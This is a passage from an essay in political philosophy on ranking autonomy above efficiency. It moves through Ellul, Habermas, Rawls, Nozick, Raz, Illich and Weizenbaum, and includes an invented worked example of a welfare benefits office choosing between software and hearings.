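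Marcuse mainly diagnoses the society he criticises, and his moral standard is its own promise that individuals would govern themselves. He does not predict that things must stay as they are. *One-Dimensional Man* says that mechanisation could free people from alien needs imposed by the world of work, so that each could "exert autonomy over a life that would be his own". He adds that central control of production could make this possible if planners directed it towards vital needs. But the planners would have to know which needs are vital, and Marcuse holds that only free individuals can settle that.

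### Ellul on methods that select themselves

Jacques Ellul, a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian, thought that changing the owners would change very little. In *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society* (1964), he argued that capitalist and communist countries were developing in the same direction. Matlack (2014) explains in *Confronting the Technological Society* that Ellul regarded technique as the defining fact of the twentieth century and considered Marx's focus on capital out of date.

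Ellul uses "technique" to mean all the methods, in every area of life, that people have worked out by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency". These include machines, but also sales scripts, filing systems and ways of teaching children to read. *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, describes the procedure. A technician analyses a problem, estimates the cost and chance of success of each available means, and recommends the most efficient one to a superior. People have long done this for bridges and armies. Ellul was struck that they had begun to do it for advertising, education and counselling, where the technique is applied to human beings.

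Teschner and Tomasi (2009), in *Technological Paradigm in Ancient Taoism*, point out that "absolute" has two meanings in this definition. People look for the most efficient method possible, and they rank every other value below efficiency. This ranking gives efficiency the same lexical priority that the strictest defence of autonomy gives to autonomy.

According to Ellul, people did not always put efficiency first. Swordsmiths once added decoration that was useless in a fight. Greek ideals of self-control, and later Christian morality and humanism, limited which methods people would adopt. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries these limits weakened, along with the guilds, villages and extended families that had upheld them. In England, for instance, landowners enclosed common land and drove peasants into the cities, where they had no community to protect them and employers could easily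 reorganise their lives around the factory.

Ellul argues that once efficiency is the only standard, choosing becomes automatic, which he calls the automatism of technical choice. If someone has measured the competing methods and one of them gives more for less, picking it takes no more deliberation than deciding whether four is greater than three. A person who adopts the best method is only recording a result, which a machine could do for him. Similarly, Ellul says that when a new surgical operation becomes possible, nobody really chooses whether surgeons will perform it.

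Matlack illustrates the process with standardised tests in American schools. Once the tests exist, teachers, officials and publishers concentrate on raising scores, and few people still ask what children's learning is for. This can happen without anyone deciding that scores matter more than understanding, because each person works on improving the part he is responsible for.

Ellul's comparison with four and three works only after people have agreed what to count. A patient with cancer of the larynx may have to choose between removing the voice box, which could give him a better chance of survival, and radiation, which could save his voice. Neither treatment is more efficient overall, because each is better at producing a different result. Automatism is therefore a poor account of choice in general, but a much better one of organisations that have settled on a single measure, as the schools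 have with test scores.

Ellul also holds that technique is independent of moral judgment. He calls this independence "autonomy", applying the word to technique and not to persons. He thinks that moral objections to a particular use of a method hardly affect whether others develop it, and that people later adjust their morals to what they have built. Teschner and Tomasi report that he quotes a remark by the French politician Jacques Soustelle, "Since it was possible, it was necessary", as a basic law of technology. Matlack gives Ellul's example of automation in factories and armies. Ellul claims that the technical possibility came first, and that the economic or political reasons that seem to explain its adoption followed.

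This is hard to believe as a general law. Engineers can make many things that nobody builds, because they cost too much or few people want them. Marcuse's essay better explains the cases that do fit. In a competitive market, he notes, an advantage that one firm gains becomes a necessity for the rest, "on pain of defeat". A mill owner who would rather not speed up his looms may have to, because the owner down the road has done it. This pressure comes from other people's choices, and a law that applies to every mill can remove it.

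### Whether anyone is left to choose

Many critics, including the historian Christopher Lasch, called Ellul a technological determinist, meaning he thought technology fixes the course of society whatever people want. If they are right, his view implies that asking people to put autonomy before efficiency is pointless, because nobody can do it. Ellul sometimes encourages this reading. In a passage that appears in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), he writes that the people who are supposed to master technique have already adapted to it and so cannot master it "with any independence". This presumably applies to Ellul and his readers too.

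In his foreword, Ellul denies that he is a determinist. He calls his account an extrapolation that is never more than probable and that events may prove false. He says things will go as he describes if people do not pull themselves together and assert themselves. The book is therefore a conditional prediction based on a diagnosis of present trends. Ellul also says he is describing society as a whole, where one person's acts have no influence "here and now". This leaves individuals free to act, even if they do not change much.

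Some of Ellul's interpreters think he exaggerated on purpose. He says that jazz enslaves people and that progressive schooling is a hidden way of adapting children to society. Matlack calls such remarks "rotten sociology" if Ellul meant them literally, but thinks he may have been following a trend to its extreme to show readers where it led. Matlack admits that readers often cannot tell which Ellul is doing, and thinks this may be the book's most serious weakness. *The future (and the now) according to Jacques Ellul* (2012) also finds him less fatalistic than his critics claim, and says that his way forward requires self-criticism, humility and overcoming the fear of real freedom.

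If the book is a conditional prediction, Ellul's readers can still act on it, but his claim that technique is independent of moral judgment becomes weaker. If people can still assert themselves, how often they have done so matters. *Technique and Control* itself credits socialist ideas, reform movements, protests and unions with winning workers a larger share of technology's benefits, including shorter working days. Many mill owners thinking only of output would not have shortened the day. Ellul could answer that such gains mostly reconciled workers to technique, and *Technique and Control* agrees that the gains convinced many people of its benefits. Even so, workers and reformers had set a limit for reasons other than efficiency.

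Ellul's most constructive proposal is what he calls an ethics of non-power. He worked on it in *Theology and Technique* (2024), which he drafted in the 1970s but never finished. His family and several scholars completed the book from his outline and notes. According to Matlack, the main idea is that people should agree not to do everything they are capable of. They would decline to push certain technical means to the maximum, in private and public life. For example, a town council with the money and equipment to film every street all day might decide not to. Ellul thinks that people become free, and able to control technique rationally, only when they can give something up in this way.

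Non-power resembles a side constraint that people place on themselves, since they give up a means without first calculating whether they would gain by using it. Ellul does not say which means they should give up, or how enough people would come to agree. Agreement matters more where people compete, because the mill owner who abstains alone may go bankrupt. Ellul distrusted legislation, the obvious remedy. After less than a year on Bordeaux's city council, he concluded that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy. He had more faith in local work, and believed he had helped convince police and officials that young offenders' troubles often came from faults in society. If he had that effect, a few people's acts can influence institutions after all.

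The autonomy Ellul wants to protect is the ability to judge technique from outside it and to act from many motives, not only efficiency. He did not think people could achieve this by reason alone. Christianity Today's *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul* explains that he understood freedom as God's gift in response to human hope. Readers who do not share his faith can still adopt non-power as a policy, but they lose his explanation of how people already shaped by technique could come to want it.

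### Habermas on political questions in technical form

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a secular explanation. His essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), written for Marcuse's seventieth birthday, distinguishes two kinds of action. In purposive action, a person pursues a given goal by means chosen through experience or calculation. If he makes a mistake, he fails, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. In communicative action, people follow norms that they all understand and recognise, such as the norm that a person keeps her promises. Someone who breaks a promise may get exactly what she wanted, but she has wronged others by violating an expectation they were entitled to have, and they can ask her to justify herself.

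A hospital manager who wants to reduce waiting times faces both technical questions and what Habermas calls practical ones. Finding the timetable with the shortest average wait is a technical problem, and a computer may well solve it. Whether patients in severe pain should go first, even if the average wait then rises, is a practical question. People can answer it only by giving each other reasons and trying to agree on a rule, because they can't work out what they owe to a patient in pain from more data about the timetable.

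Habermas argued that Western governments were presenting practical questions as technical ones. After the crises of earlier capitalism, governments took on the task of keeping the economy stable and growing, and they justified their policies mainly by whether growth and security continued. Experts can do this work without public debate, which may even hinder it. Citizens then choose between teams of administrators but do not discuss how they want to live, and scientific progress seems to determine what any sensible government must do. Habermas called this outlook an ideology because it hides the fact that people could discuss these goals and choose others.

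This answers the worry about determinism better than Ellul does. Habermas says that no society has actually become a technocracy, one in which experts really do settle everything by technical means. What has spread is the belief that there is nothing to discuss, and people can give up a belief once they see that it is false. He also disagrees with Marcuse, who sometimes hoped for a wholly new kind of science and technology. For Habermas, tools extend what human hands, eyes and brains already do, and no other kind of technology could take their place. The trouble starts when people carry technical reasoning over into questions that need agreement. (The philosopher Andrew Feenberg later replied that people can redesign technology itself to serve other values.)

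Habermas also makes a moral argument that people should settle common affairs in discussion free from domination. He means the autonomy of citizens acting together, which is close to the word's first use for cities that made their own laws. Schmidt might have been content with his pay and still lacked this autonomy, because he had no part in deciding what the workshop was for.

Technical and practical questions are hard to separate. An economist who reports the unemployment rate has already decided whether to count people who have given up looking for work. Habermas could reply that citizens can discuss that decision too. A harder case is a parliament that openly debates monetary policy and then hands it to an independent central bank because voters tend to prefer low interest rates before an election. The public has then chosen to let experts decide without public debate. This seems compatible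 with Habermas's argument as long as citizens can reopen the question, much as Kant allowed a church to have a creed but not to swear never to change it.

### Drudgery and other values

Efficiency can also increase autonomy, though the critics of this period can sound as if it only takes autonomy away. *Technique and Control* lists shorter days, less manual labour, and better nutrition and sanitation among the benefits of technology that eventually reached the working classes. For many people, these gains did more for personal autonomy than any amount of advice to think for themselves, because a labourer who works 12 hours a day has little time to live by his own values.

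Marcuse wrote in 1941 that technology hampers individuals only to the extent that it is tied to a social order that keeps goods scarce, and that campaigns against technology teach people to distrust the instruments that could free them. He thought that the less time people needed to spend on necessities, the more they could develop as individuals.

Efficiency makes free time possible but does not produce it by itself. Suppose a new machine lets a factory make in five hours what used to take ten. The owner can keep the ten-hour day and double the output, dismiss half the workers, or keep everyone and halve the day. Output per hour of work is the same in all three cases, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Someone has to decide, and Marcuse and Habermas are most convincing when they ask who that is.

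Teschner and Tomasi argue that efficiency need not push out other values. They retell a story from the *Chuang Tzu*, an ancient Taoist text, about a butcher called Cook Ting who has not sharpened his knife in 19 years. Other cooks hack at the meat and often need new knives, but he guides his blade through the gaps between the joints, where nothing resists it. His movements are so graceful that a ruler who watches him says he has learned from the butcher how to care for life. Teschner and Tomasi conclude that the most efficient action fits moral and aesthetic values, because working against them creates resistance.

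This is true of Cook Ting but not of everyone. An employer may meet the least resistance by manipulating his workers so skilfully that nobody complains, and Marcuse's highway is smooth in this sense. The story does show that an efficient worker can still use his own judgment. Cook Ting and Schmidt both waste very little effort, but Cook Ting sees for himself where to cut, while Schmidt lifts when a man with a watch tells him to.

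## How liberal theories rank freedom above efficiency, 1971–1986

Habermas wanted citizens to discuss how they should live, including what they would give up for growth, but he left the outcome to them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls tried to work out what free and equal people would agree to if none could shape the agreement in their own favour. He starts by ranking justice above efficiency, writing that people must reform or abolish unjust laws and institutions "no matter how efficient and well-arranged" these are.

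### Rawls's two priority rules

Rawls proposes two principles of justice. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can enjoy together. The second requires social and economic inequalities to do the most for the least advantaged, a requirement Rawls calls the difference principle. These inequalities must also be attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach.

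These principles can conflict with each other and with other aims, so Rawls adds two priority rules. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2019) reproduces his final wording. Under the first rule, basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A law may limit a liberty if doing so strengthens the whole system of liberties everyone shares. For example, a rule about taking turns limits each speaker in an assembly so that all can speak. A law may give some people less liberty than others only if those with less could accept it. Under the second rule, both parts of the second principle come before efficiency and the sum of everyone's advantages, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle.

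Rawls ranks justice above both efficiency and the sum of advantages. He uses "efficiency" to mean Pareto efficiency, and points out that even serfdom could be efficient in this sense if no reform could help the serfs without making the landowners worse off. The sum of advantages is closer to what a manager means by efficiency, because it usually rises when a method gets more out of the same resources.

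The ranking is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary. Someone comparing two constitutions looks first at the basic liberties, and turns to fair opportunity only if they are equal on liberty. Efficiency can decide only between arrangements that tie on every other comparison.

This ranking still leaves room for efficiency, which also matters to the difference principle. If the prospect of high earnings leads entrepreneurs to innovate and run things more efficiently, and the benefits eventually reach unskilled workers, Rawls considers the higher earnings just. But his first priority rule forbids people from giving up certain political rights in return for large economic gains, even if their votes would hardly have affected policy. The rule holds even when the exchange might make everyone richer and would leave nobody in anything like slavery.

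Rawls's main argument for his principles is a thought experiment called the original position. People choose the rules of their society without knowing their class, talents, religion or aims in life. He thinks they would choose cautiously, by comparing the worst outcome of each option and taking the option whose worst outcome is best. This is the maximin rule. He illustrates it with three decisions, each of which could turn out in three ways:

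| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Decision 2 | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Decision 3 | $500 | $600 | $800 |

Maximin favours the third decision, which gains at least $500. But if the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average gain, about $633 against $433 for each of the others, so the example does little to distinguish maximin from choosing the highest average. The two methods lead to different choices if, for example, the third circumstance has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. The second decision then averages $1,255 and the third only $775, and most people would want a good reason to ignore the difference.

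Rawls gives three reasons why people in the original position should ignore it. They have almost no idea of the odds. They care little about gains above the minimum they can be sure of. And some of the alternatives could be intolerable, since a society that maximised total welfare might seriously infringe some people's liberty. The second reason is the weak one. Rawls supports it partly by saying that people who accept the priority of liberty have no wish to risk their liberties for greater wealth. That is true, but it assumes the priority of liberty and so can't be an argument for it.

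### Hart's objection and a Kantian reply

In the 1971 edition, Rawls also argued that as people become better off, their remaining material wants are less urgent, and they care more about their spiritual and cultural interests and about having some control over the rules they live under. Beyond some point, he says, it becomes irrational from the standpoint of the original position to accept less liberty in return for more wealth. Pomona College's notes on the dispute quote the passage.

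The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority" (1973) that people in the original position cannot tell whether ranking liberty first would serve them, because they do not know what they will want. One may turn out to be poor, care much more about income than voting, and live in a society that forbids trading one for the other. Another may treasure her vote and live in a society that has traded it away. A cautious chooser would have to know which of them is worse off, and that depends on how strongly each feels, which nobody in the original position knows. Hart also thought people might sensibly accept fewer political rights for a time if this quickly made them prosperous and they could regain the rights later. He suspected that Rawls had quietly assumed his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who counts political activity among the best things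 in life.

This is a strong objection to the argument from prosperity, which Rawls later withdrew. The priority of liberty then needed another defence, and Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, looks for one among Rawls's other arguments.

Taylor finds that most of Rawls's arguments for the priority of liberty fail to show that this priority is absolute. Rawls argues, for instance, that equal liberties support everyone's self-respect by giving rich and poor the same public standing. Taylor agrees that this makes liberty very important, but he denies that it means liberty may never give way, since a ban on denying the Holocaust, applied equally to everyone, would hardly lower anyone's standing. He says Rawls commits an "inference fallacy" by concluding that a liberty has absolute priority because it serves an important interest. Rawls also argues that people should not agree to principles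 they might find unbearable to live under. A believer who expects damnation if she obeys a law, for example, may be unable to obey it. Taylor finds this argument convincing for religious freedom and control over one's own body, but much weaker for free speech, which stable democracies restrict in quite different ways without making life intolerable.

The argument Taylor defends starts from the claim that free persons care most about being able to form and revise their aims, and only then about achieving the aims they happen to have. He gives the Kantian reason that someone who can stand back from her desires and decide which to keep is the author of her life. Without this ability, her circumstances would determine how she lives. If the interest in forming and revising aims has absolute priority, so do the liberties it requires. For example, a woman who grew up in a strict sect may decide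 to stay, but the decision is really hers only if she has been able to read and hear about other ways of living.

Taylor also has to limit the rule to societies rich enough for their citizens to form plans of life, which takes schools, media and some leisure. Until a society reaches that point, it may restrict liberties if that is the best way to get there. This partly answers Hart's case of a poor country that wants to grow. The protection also differs between liberties. Nothing can make up for a ban on discussing a topic, because people can no longer think the topic through. But if cheaper criminal procedures slightly raise the risk of arbitrary arrest, more public money for the media might leave people just as able to form and revise their plans as before. Here the Kantian argument secures a minimum and allows trade-offs beyond it.

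Equal voting rights are even harder to defend. Taylor imagines a lottery that picks 10% of citizens to vote in each election and saves the other 90% the time. If the lottery is truly random, politicians still have to please a fair sample of the country, so free speech and the other civil liberties may be just as safe. The lottery is hard to fault as an efficiency measure. Taylor thinks a defender of equal voting rights has to say that people exercise their sense of justice by helping to make the law, and that the lottery would take this away from most of them. This defense relies on a view of citizens quite close to the public-spirited ideal that Hart accused Rawls of assuming.

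Anyone who accepts Taylor's ranking of interests can answer Hart, but must also accept that no improvement in carrying out one's plans is worth even the slightest loss in the ability to revise them. People often make that exchange. A young doctor, for example, may take a post she loves even though its hours leave her no time to consider whether medicine suits her. Taylor could reply that she is free to do this because the rule restricts laws, not private decisions.

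### What Rawls does not rank

Rawls's two principles apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, the main institutions that assign rights and distribute wealth, so they do not rank every personal choice above every gain in efficiency. He warns against treating an "administrative allotment of goods to specific persons" as a small model of a just society, and says that neither principle applies to such allotments.

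The list of basic liberties is also short. It covers voting and holding office, free speech and assembly, liberty of thought and conscience, freedom of the person, owning personal property, and protection against arbitrary arrest. It does not include choosing one's route to work or deciding how to do one's job. When the overseer at Bethlehem Steel told Schmidt when to lift and when to rest, Schmidt lost a good deal of control over his day but none of these liberties. Rawls would have more to say about how the company divided the gain.

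The first priority rule applies to some uses of technology. Suppose a government could catch tax fraud much more cheaply by punishing anyone who published advice on avoiding tax. Under the rule, the saving could not justify restricting speech. The rule would not normally apply if the government replaced its paper tax forms with an app, even if some taxpayers strongly preferred paper.

### Nozick's side constraints

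In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Rawls's Harvard colleague Robert Nozick argues that rights work differently from goals. He gives the example of a mob that is killing and burning in a town because of a crime. An official could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the official's goal is to minimize violations of rights, he should do it, since one violation would prevent many. Nozick calls this goal a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. He holds that the innocent man's rights are side constraints, which limit how the official may pursue any goal, however much good would come of violating them.

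Rawls's priority of liberty and side constraints both stop efficiency from outweighing a right, but Rawls allows a law to limit liberty if this strengthens the system of liberties that everyone shares. He accepts conscription, for example, when a country needs it to defend its liberty. A side constraint against forcing people to fight would forbid conscription even then.

Nozick bases his constraints on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. Suppose someone borrows a tool on condition that he does not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a set amount. The object is still a tool. It stops being one, in that respect, only if no gain can override the limit. By this reasoning, an office that respects people's decisions until the savings become large enough is still treating them as tools.

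Nozick adds an argument from the separateness of persons. A man who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and he gets the benefit himself. Nozick rejects the conclusion some people draw from such cases, that society may impose a loss on one person for a greater benefit to others. He says society is not a larger person who suffers the loss and then enjoys the benefit. The individual who loses has only one life, and the benefit goes to other people.

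Nozick doubts that an autonomous choice matters much by itself. He imagines a being that could choose only once, between flavours of ice cream, and would then forget the choice, and he asks whether anyone would have a strong reason to let it choose. He thinks it matters more that people can form a picture of their life as a whole and act on it. He conjectures that people give their lives meaning in this way, but admits that he cannot yet explain why this should restrict what others may do. If he is right, decisions that shape a life deserve much more protection than isolated ones, and a program that makes only minor, isolated choices for people is not much of a threat.

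*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick's argument from separateness slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Even if nobody exists entirely for the benefit of others, it doesn't follow that nobody can ever be required to bear any burden for them. Shoving a stranger aside to reach a drowning child uses force on the stranger without his consent, but few people would call it wrong. Nozick leaves open whether people may break a constraint to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, the limit on sacrificing people starts to look like a very strong default rather than an absolute rule.

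Nozick's constraints also cover less than a defender of autonomy might hope. In politics they mainly forbid physical aggression. In his view, failing to give someone what she badly needs does not violate her rights, but taxing others to provide it violates theirs. The form of a side constraint is more widely useful than the content he gave it, and a person can adopt the form without becoming a libertarian.

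### Raz on an autonomous life

Rawls and Nozick mostly discuss what others may not do to a person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, asks what else she needs to be the author of her own life. He gives three conditions: the mental abilities to form aims and plan how to reach them, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

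Raz uses two imaginary people to explain the second condition. A man has fallen into a pit where he has enough food to survive but can hardly move. He can decide little besides when to eat and when to scratch his ear. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so she can think only about staying alive. Nobody is coercing either of them, but neither leads an autonomous life, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only terrible ones. Having many options is not enough either, since, as Raz remarks, a choice among hundreds of identical houses offers no real variety.

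Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, highlights Raz's distinction between autonomy as a capacity, which the three conditions make possible, and autonomy as an achievement, which means using that capacity to a meaningful extent. Someone with every option open may still drift and so never achieve autonomy. Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good. A government that removes a worthless or wicked option therefore takes nothing of value from anyone, provided it does not infringe basic liberties. Mill would have been uneasy about this, but *Freedom and Autonomy*, the chapter in which Raz develops the view, also defends a version of Mill's harm principle, under which governments may promote good ways of life but should coerce people only to prevent harm.

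Several philosophers think Raz ties autonomy too tightly to the good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds it too strong to say that bad options make no difference to autonomy's value. A clerk who could easily steal but doesn't is living by her own standards in a way that a clerk with no chance to steal may not be. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people cannot have an adequate range of options unless some of those options are immoral in certain respects. He also argues that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is at odds with eagerly welcoming new technology. This is plausible for anyone partway through a long plan. A typesetter who has spent ten years mastering his trade loses the option he built his life around when a machine makes it obsolete, even if the machine creates several new options for school-leavers.

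Raz's theory does not support simply ranking autonomy above efficiency, because more output can help people who lack worthwhile options but adds little to the autonomy of people who already have enough of them.

### When to follow someone else's directive

Raz also explains how a person can obey someone else without giving up her reason. His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base his decision on the reasons that already apply to them. Once he has decided, they should act on his decision rather than their own view of the case. Treating his ruling as merely one more consideration would defeat the purpose of going to him.

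A directive deserves this treatment if it meets two conditions. The first, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis, is that a person would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the directive than by following her own judgment. The second, which he later called the independence condition, is that acting correctly on the matter is more important than deciding for oneself.

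A skier reads that the avalanche service has closed a slope. The service has measured the snow and she has not, so she is more likely to avoid an avalanche if she obeys, and judging the snow for herself is not especially valuable. She might well be happier if she also obeyed a matchmaker with an excellent record who told her whom to marry, so the matchmaker passes the first part of the test. But the matchmaker fails the second part, because most people would think the skier should choose her own husband even at some risk of choosing badly.

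The first part applies differently to different people. Raz says a government agency may have authority on drug safety over most citizens but not over a leading pharmacologist who knows more than it does. The first part also depends only on results, so an accurate machine might satisfy it as easily as an official.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that good results are not enough to give someone authority. A man might have a better pension if he did everything a financial expert told him. He would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to order him to save, and he does not wrong her if he spends the money. Darwall seems right about commands, but his objection matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on advice, who only needs to know whether he has good reason to follow it.

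Only the second part of Raz's test protects autonomy, and he does not list the matters that people should decide for themselves. Kant would include questions of duty, and Mill would add choices that exercise a person's faculties. Two people can therefore accept Raz's test, agree about how accurate an adviser is, and still disagree about whether to follow the advice.

### Four kinds of priority in a benefits office

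In an invented example, an office has to decide 10,000 claims for a welfare benefit. Software alone takes 1 minute a claim and gets 6% wrong. A caseworker who hears the claimant in person takes 30 minutes and gets 8% wrong. The office estimates that each error takes up 40 hours of staff and claimant time combined. Its third option is to hold hearings only for the 15% of claimants who ask for one.

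| | Hours spent on claims | Errors | Total with errors at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 167 | 600 | 24,167 |
| A hearing for everyone | 5,000 | 800 | 37,000 |
| A hearing for the 15% who ask | 892 | 630 | 26,092 |

Compared with software alone, hearing everyone takes about 4,833 more hours and produces 200 more errors. Those errors count as 8,000 hours, so the total difference is 12,833 hours, or 1.28 hours per claimant. Hearing only those who ask adds 1,925 hours compared with software alone.

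Someone who simply weighs autonomy against efficiency needs to know how much a hearing is worth to the claimants. If it is worth more than 1.28 hours to the average claimant, the office should hear everyone. Suppose the 1,500 people who ask would each give up three hours to be heard, and the other 8,500 would each give up 20 minutes. Hearing everyone is then worth about 7,333 hours, much less than the time it requires. Hearing only those who ask is worth 4,500 hours, more than twice the time it requires. These results depend heavily on the error rates. If caseworkers got fewer than about 4.8% of claims wrong, hearing everyone would require less time than the alternatives, and the office could prefer it without valuing autonomy at all.

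Under lexical priority, the 4,833 hours saved do not count. If the office puts being heard first, it must hear all 10,000 people, even at ten times the cost. If it instead puts first each claimant's choice of whether to be heard, 1,500 hearings would fully satisfy the rule. Rawls supports neither version, since deciding individual claims is administration, and a hearing with a caseworker is not one of his basic liberties. His second principle might apply to the law that sets up the benefit. It would favour whichever system did most for the least advantaged over their lives, and they might prefer that the state use the money from the saved hours for higher payments.

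A side constraint has to specify an act that the office may not perform. "Never refuse a hearing to a claimant who asks for one" qualifies, because the office can obey it. "Never wrongly refuse a claim" would force the office to close, because every method makes some mistakes. The office may then use software for the other 8,500 claimants if they knew they could ask for a hearing, because consent lifts a constraint of this kind. The constraint would still hold if the hearings took 19,250 hours instead of 1,925. Nozick would not have endorsed it, because he thought the state should not tax people to pay benefits at all.

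Under a presumption, the office hears claimants unless it can give a strong enough reason not to. It has quite a good reason not to hear everyone, since 200 more claimants would get a wrong decision and most of the 10,000 did not ask to be heard. Its reason for refusing the 1,500 who did ask is much weaker, since hearing them would take 725 hours of staff time and lead to 30 errors. A presumption differs from plain weighing mainly in close cases, where it favours the hearing. It differs from a side constraint when the consequences of holding hearings become extreme. If a flood brought in 200,000 claims in a week and hearings would delay everyone's rent money by months, the office could suspend hearings.

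Hearings on request look good on three of the four views and on one reading of lexical priority, but the figures leave out two difficulties. The table is based on the assumption that the people who ask have ordinary claims, when they may well have unusual ones that the software handles badly. If it got 12% of their claims wrong and caseworkers still got 8% wrong, the hearings would prevent 60 errors, worth 2,400 hours, which is more time than the hearings would take. But some claimants who need a hearing most may be too ill or too frightened of officials to ask for one.

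A mistake can also reduce a claimant's autonomy. Suppose half of all errors are wrongful refusals. Software alone then wrongly refuses 300 people, while caseworkers who hear every claimant wrongly refuse 400. One of the extra 100 may lose her flat, or give up a training course and take the first job she can find. In Raz's terms she has fewer worthwhile options, and she may lose much more control over her life than someone whose claim a program approves without a hearing. A person who puts claimants' autonomy above every saving can ignore the 4,833 hours, but she still has to decide whether hearings for 10,000 people protect more autonomy than the benefit would for those 100.

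## Limits on tools and values in design, 1973–1999

The imaginary benefits office had to choose between caseworkers and a program that somebody else had already built. Its managers might have preferred a program that showed claimants the reasons for its decisions and let them correct mistakes in their records, but nobody had offered them one. Ellul wrote about technique as a whole, so his account gives little help with that kind of choice. From the 1970s, other critics asked which tools, and which features of a tool, leave people in charge.

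### Illich on tools that grow too large

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich (1973) argued that useful tools tend to pass two thresholds as they grow. He used "tool" to mean anything people design for a purpose, including schools and hospitals. At the first threshold, new knowledge solves a clearly stated problem and people can measure the improvement. Medicine reached this threshold around 1913, when a trained doctor became more likely than not to treat a patient's standard disease effectively.

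At the second threshold, further growth starts to do more harm than good. Illich thinks medicine reached it in the mid-1950s. Some of the harm he lists is physical, such as drug-resistant microbes. But he also says that relatives stopped caring for the sick themselves, and that people could no longer call themselves ill until a professional certified it. Doctors could miss all this because they measured their progress by standards they had set.

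The evidence on health is against him. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 70 years in 1955 to about 78 in 2023, partly because people smoked less, but also in good part because treatment improved. His complaint about dependence is separate, since a patient can live longer and still have less say in her own care.

Illich's other main example is the car. He claims that past the second threshold a society spends more time on traffic than its vehicles save. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he wrote that the typical American man devoted 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That comes to 4.7 miles per hour, not much faster than walking.

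The result depends heavily on wages. If 300 of those hours are driving and 1,300 are work, a man who earns twice as much needs only 650 hours of work and averages 7.9 miles per hour. The calculation also counts every mile as a benefit, but people drive many of those miles only because planners who expected everyone to drive put homes and shops far apart. Illich thinks drivers lose their independence this way.

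Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) describes a "radical monopoly", in which one type of product shuts out what people could do for themselves. If Coca-Cola controls the soft-drink market in Nicaragua, its monopoly is not radical, because a thirsty person can still drink water. Cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles, where they had practically ruled out walking. Illich saw the same thing happening to funerals in Mexico. Families used to hold the wake, the funeral and the dinner themselves, and needed only a gravedigger and a priest. The first funeral homes had trouble finding customers, but then they gained control of new cemeteries, and legislators began to make their services compulsory.

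Illich's claim is easier to check than Marcuse's theory of false needs. A commuter in Los Angeles needs a car, and Illich can accept that she knows what she wants. He asks whether she could get to work without a car. He also remarks that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them." Her purchase is poor evidence that she approves of a city built for cars, because her own car hardly affects the city.

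Illich calls a tool convivial if anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose, without needing a certificate or stopping others from using it. The telephone qualifies, although it takes advanced engineering, because a caller with a coin can say anything to anyone. Carl Mitcham stresses in *Tools for Conviviality: Argument, Insight, Influence* (2022) that users cannot make every tool convivial through good intentions. A motorway, for example, cuts off people on foot however considerate the drivers are.

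Illich gives autonomy lexical priority over output, but only up to a minimum level of conviviality. He thinks that below this level, no amount of production can satisfy people. Above it, a community may accept some limits on creativity in return for more wealth, and may keep its trains and power stations. He never says how to find the minimum, and he wants citizens, not experts, to set limits on tools through politics. But he also says that people need protection from a radical monopoly even when most of them are happy with it. In a city where 80% of voters drive, it is hard to see how the other 20% would get that protection.

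### Weizenbaum on calculating and judging

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to put some decisions off limits to computers. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. It understood nothing, but some users confided in it, and a group of psychiatrists suggested that such a system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is largely an explanation of why.

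Calculating means reaching a result by following explicit rules, while judging means using one's experience and values to weigh things that no rule ranks. A court clerk can calculate how many days a prisoner has left to serve, but a judge has to decide how much the prisoner's remorse should count. Weizenbaum thought that people learn to judge by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people to lose. Even an American judge of great intelligence and fairness, he says, could not sit in a Japanese family court, because he has not lived the life from which its problems come, and a computer is much further from that life than he is.

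Weizenbaum grants that computers can make legal and psychiatric decisions and may even get some of them right. He objects that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection is a side constraint on the people who build and use computers, and it would still hold if computers became more accurate. Elsewhere he makes a weaker argument, that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom until we know how to make them wise. That argument would no longer apply if somebody found out how.

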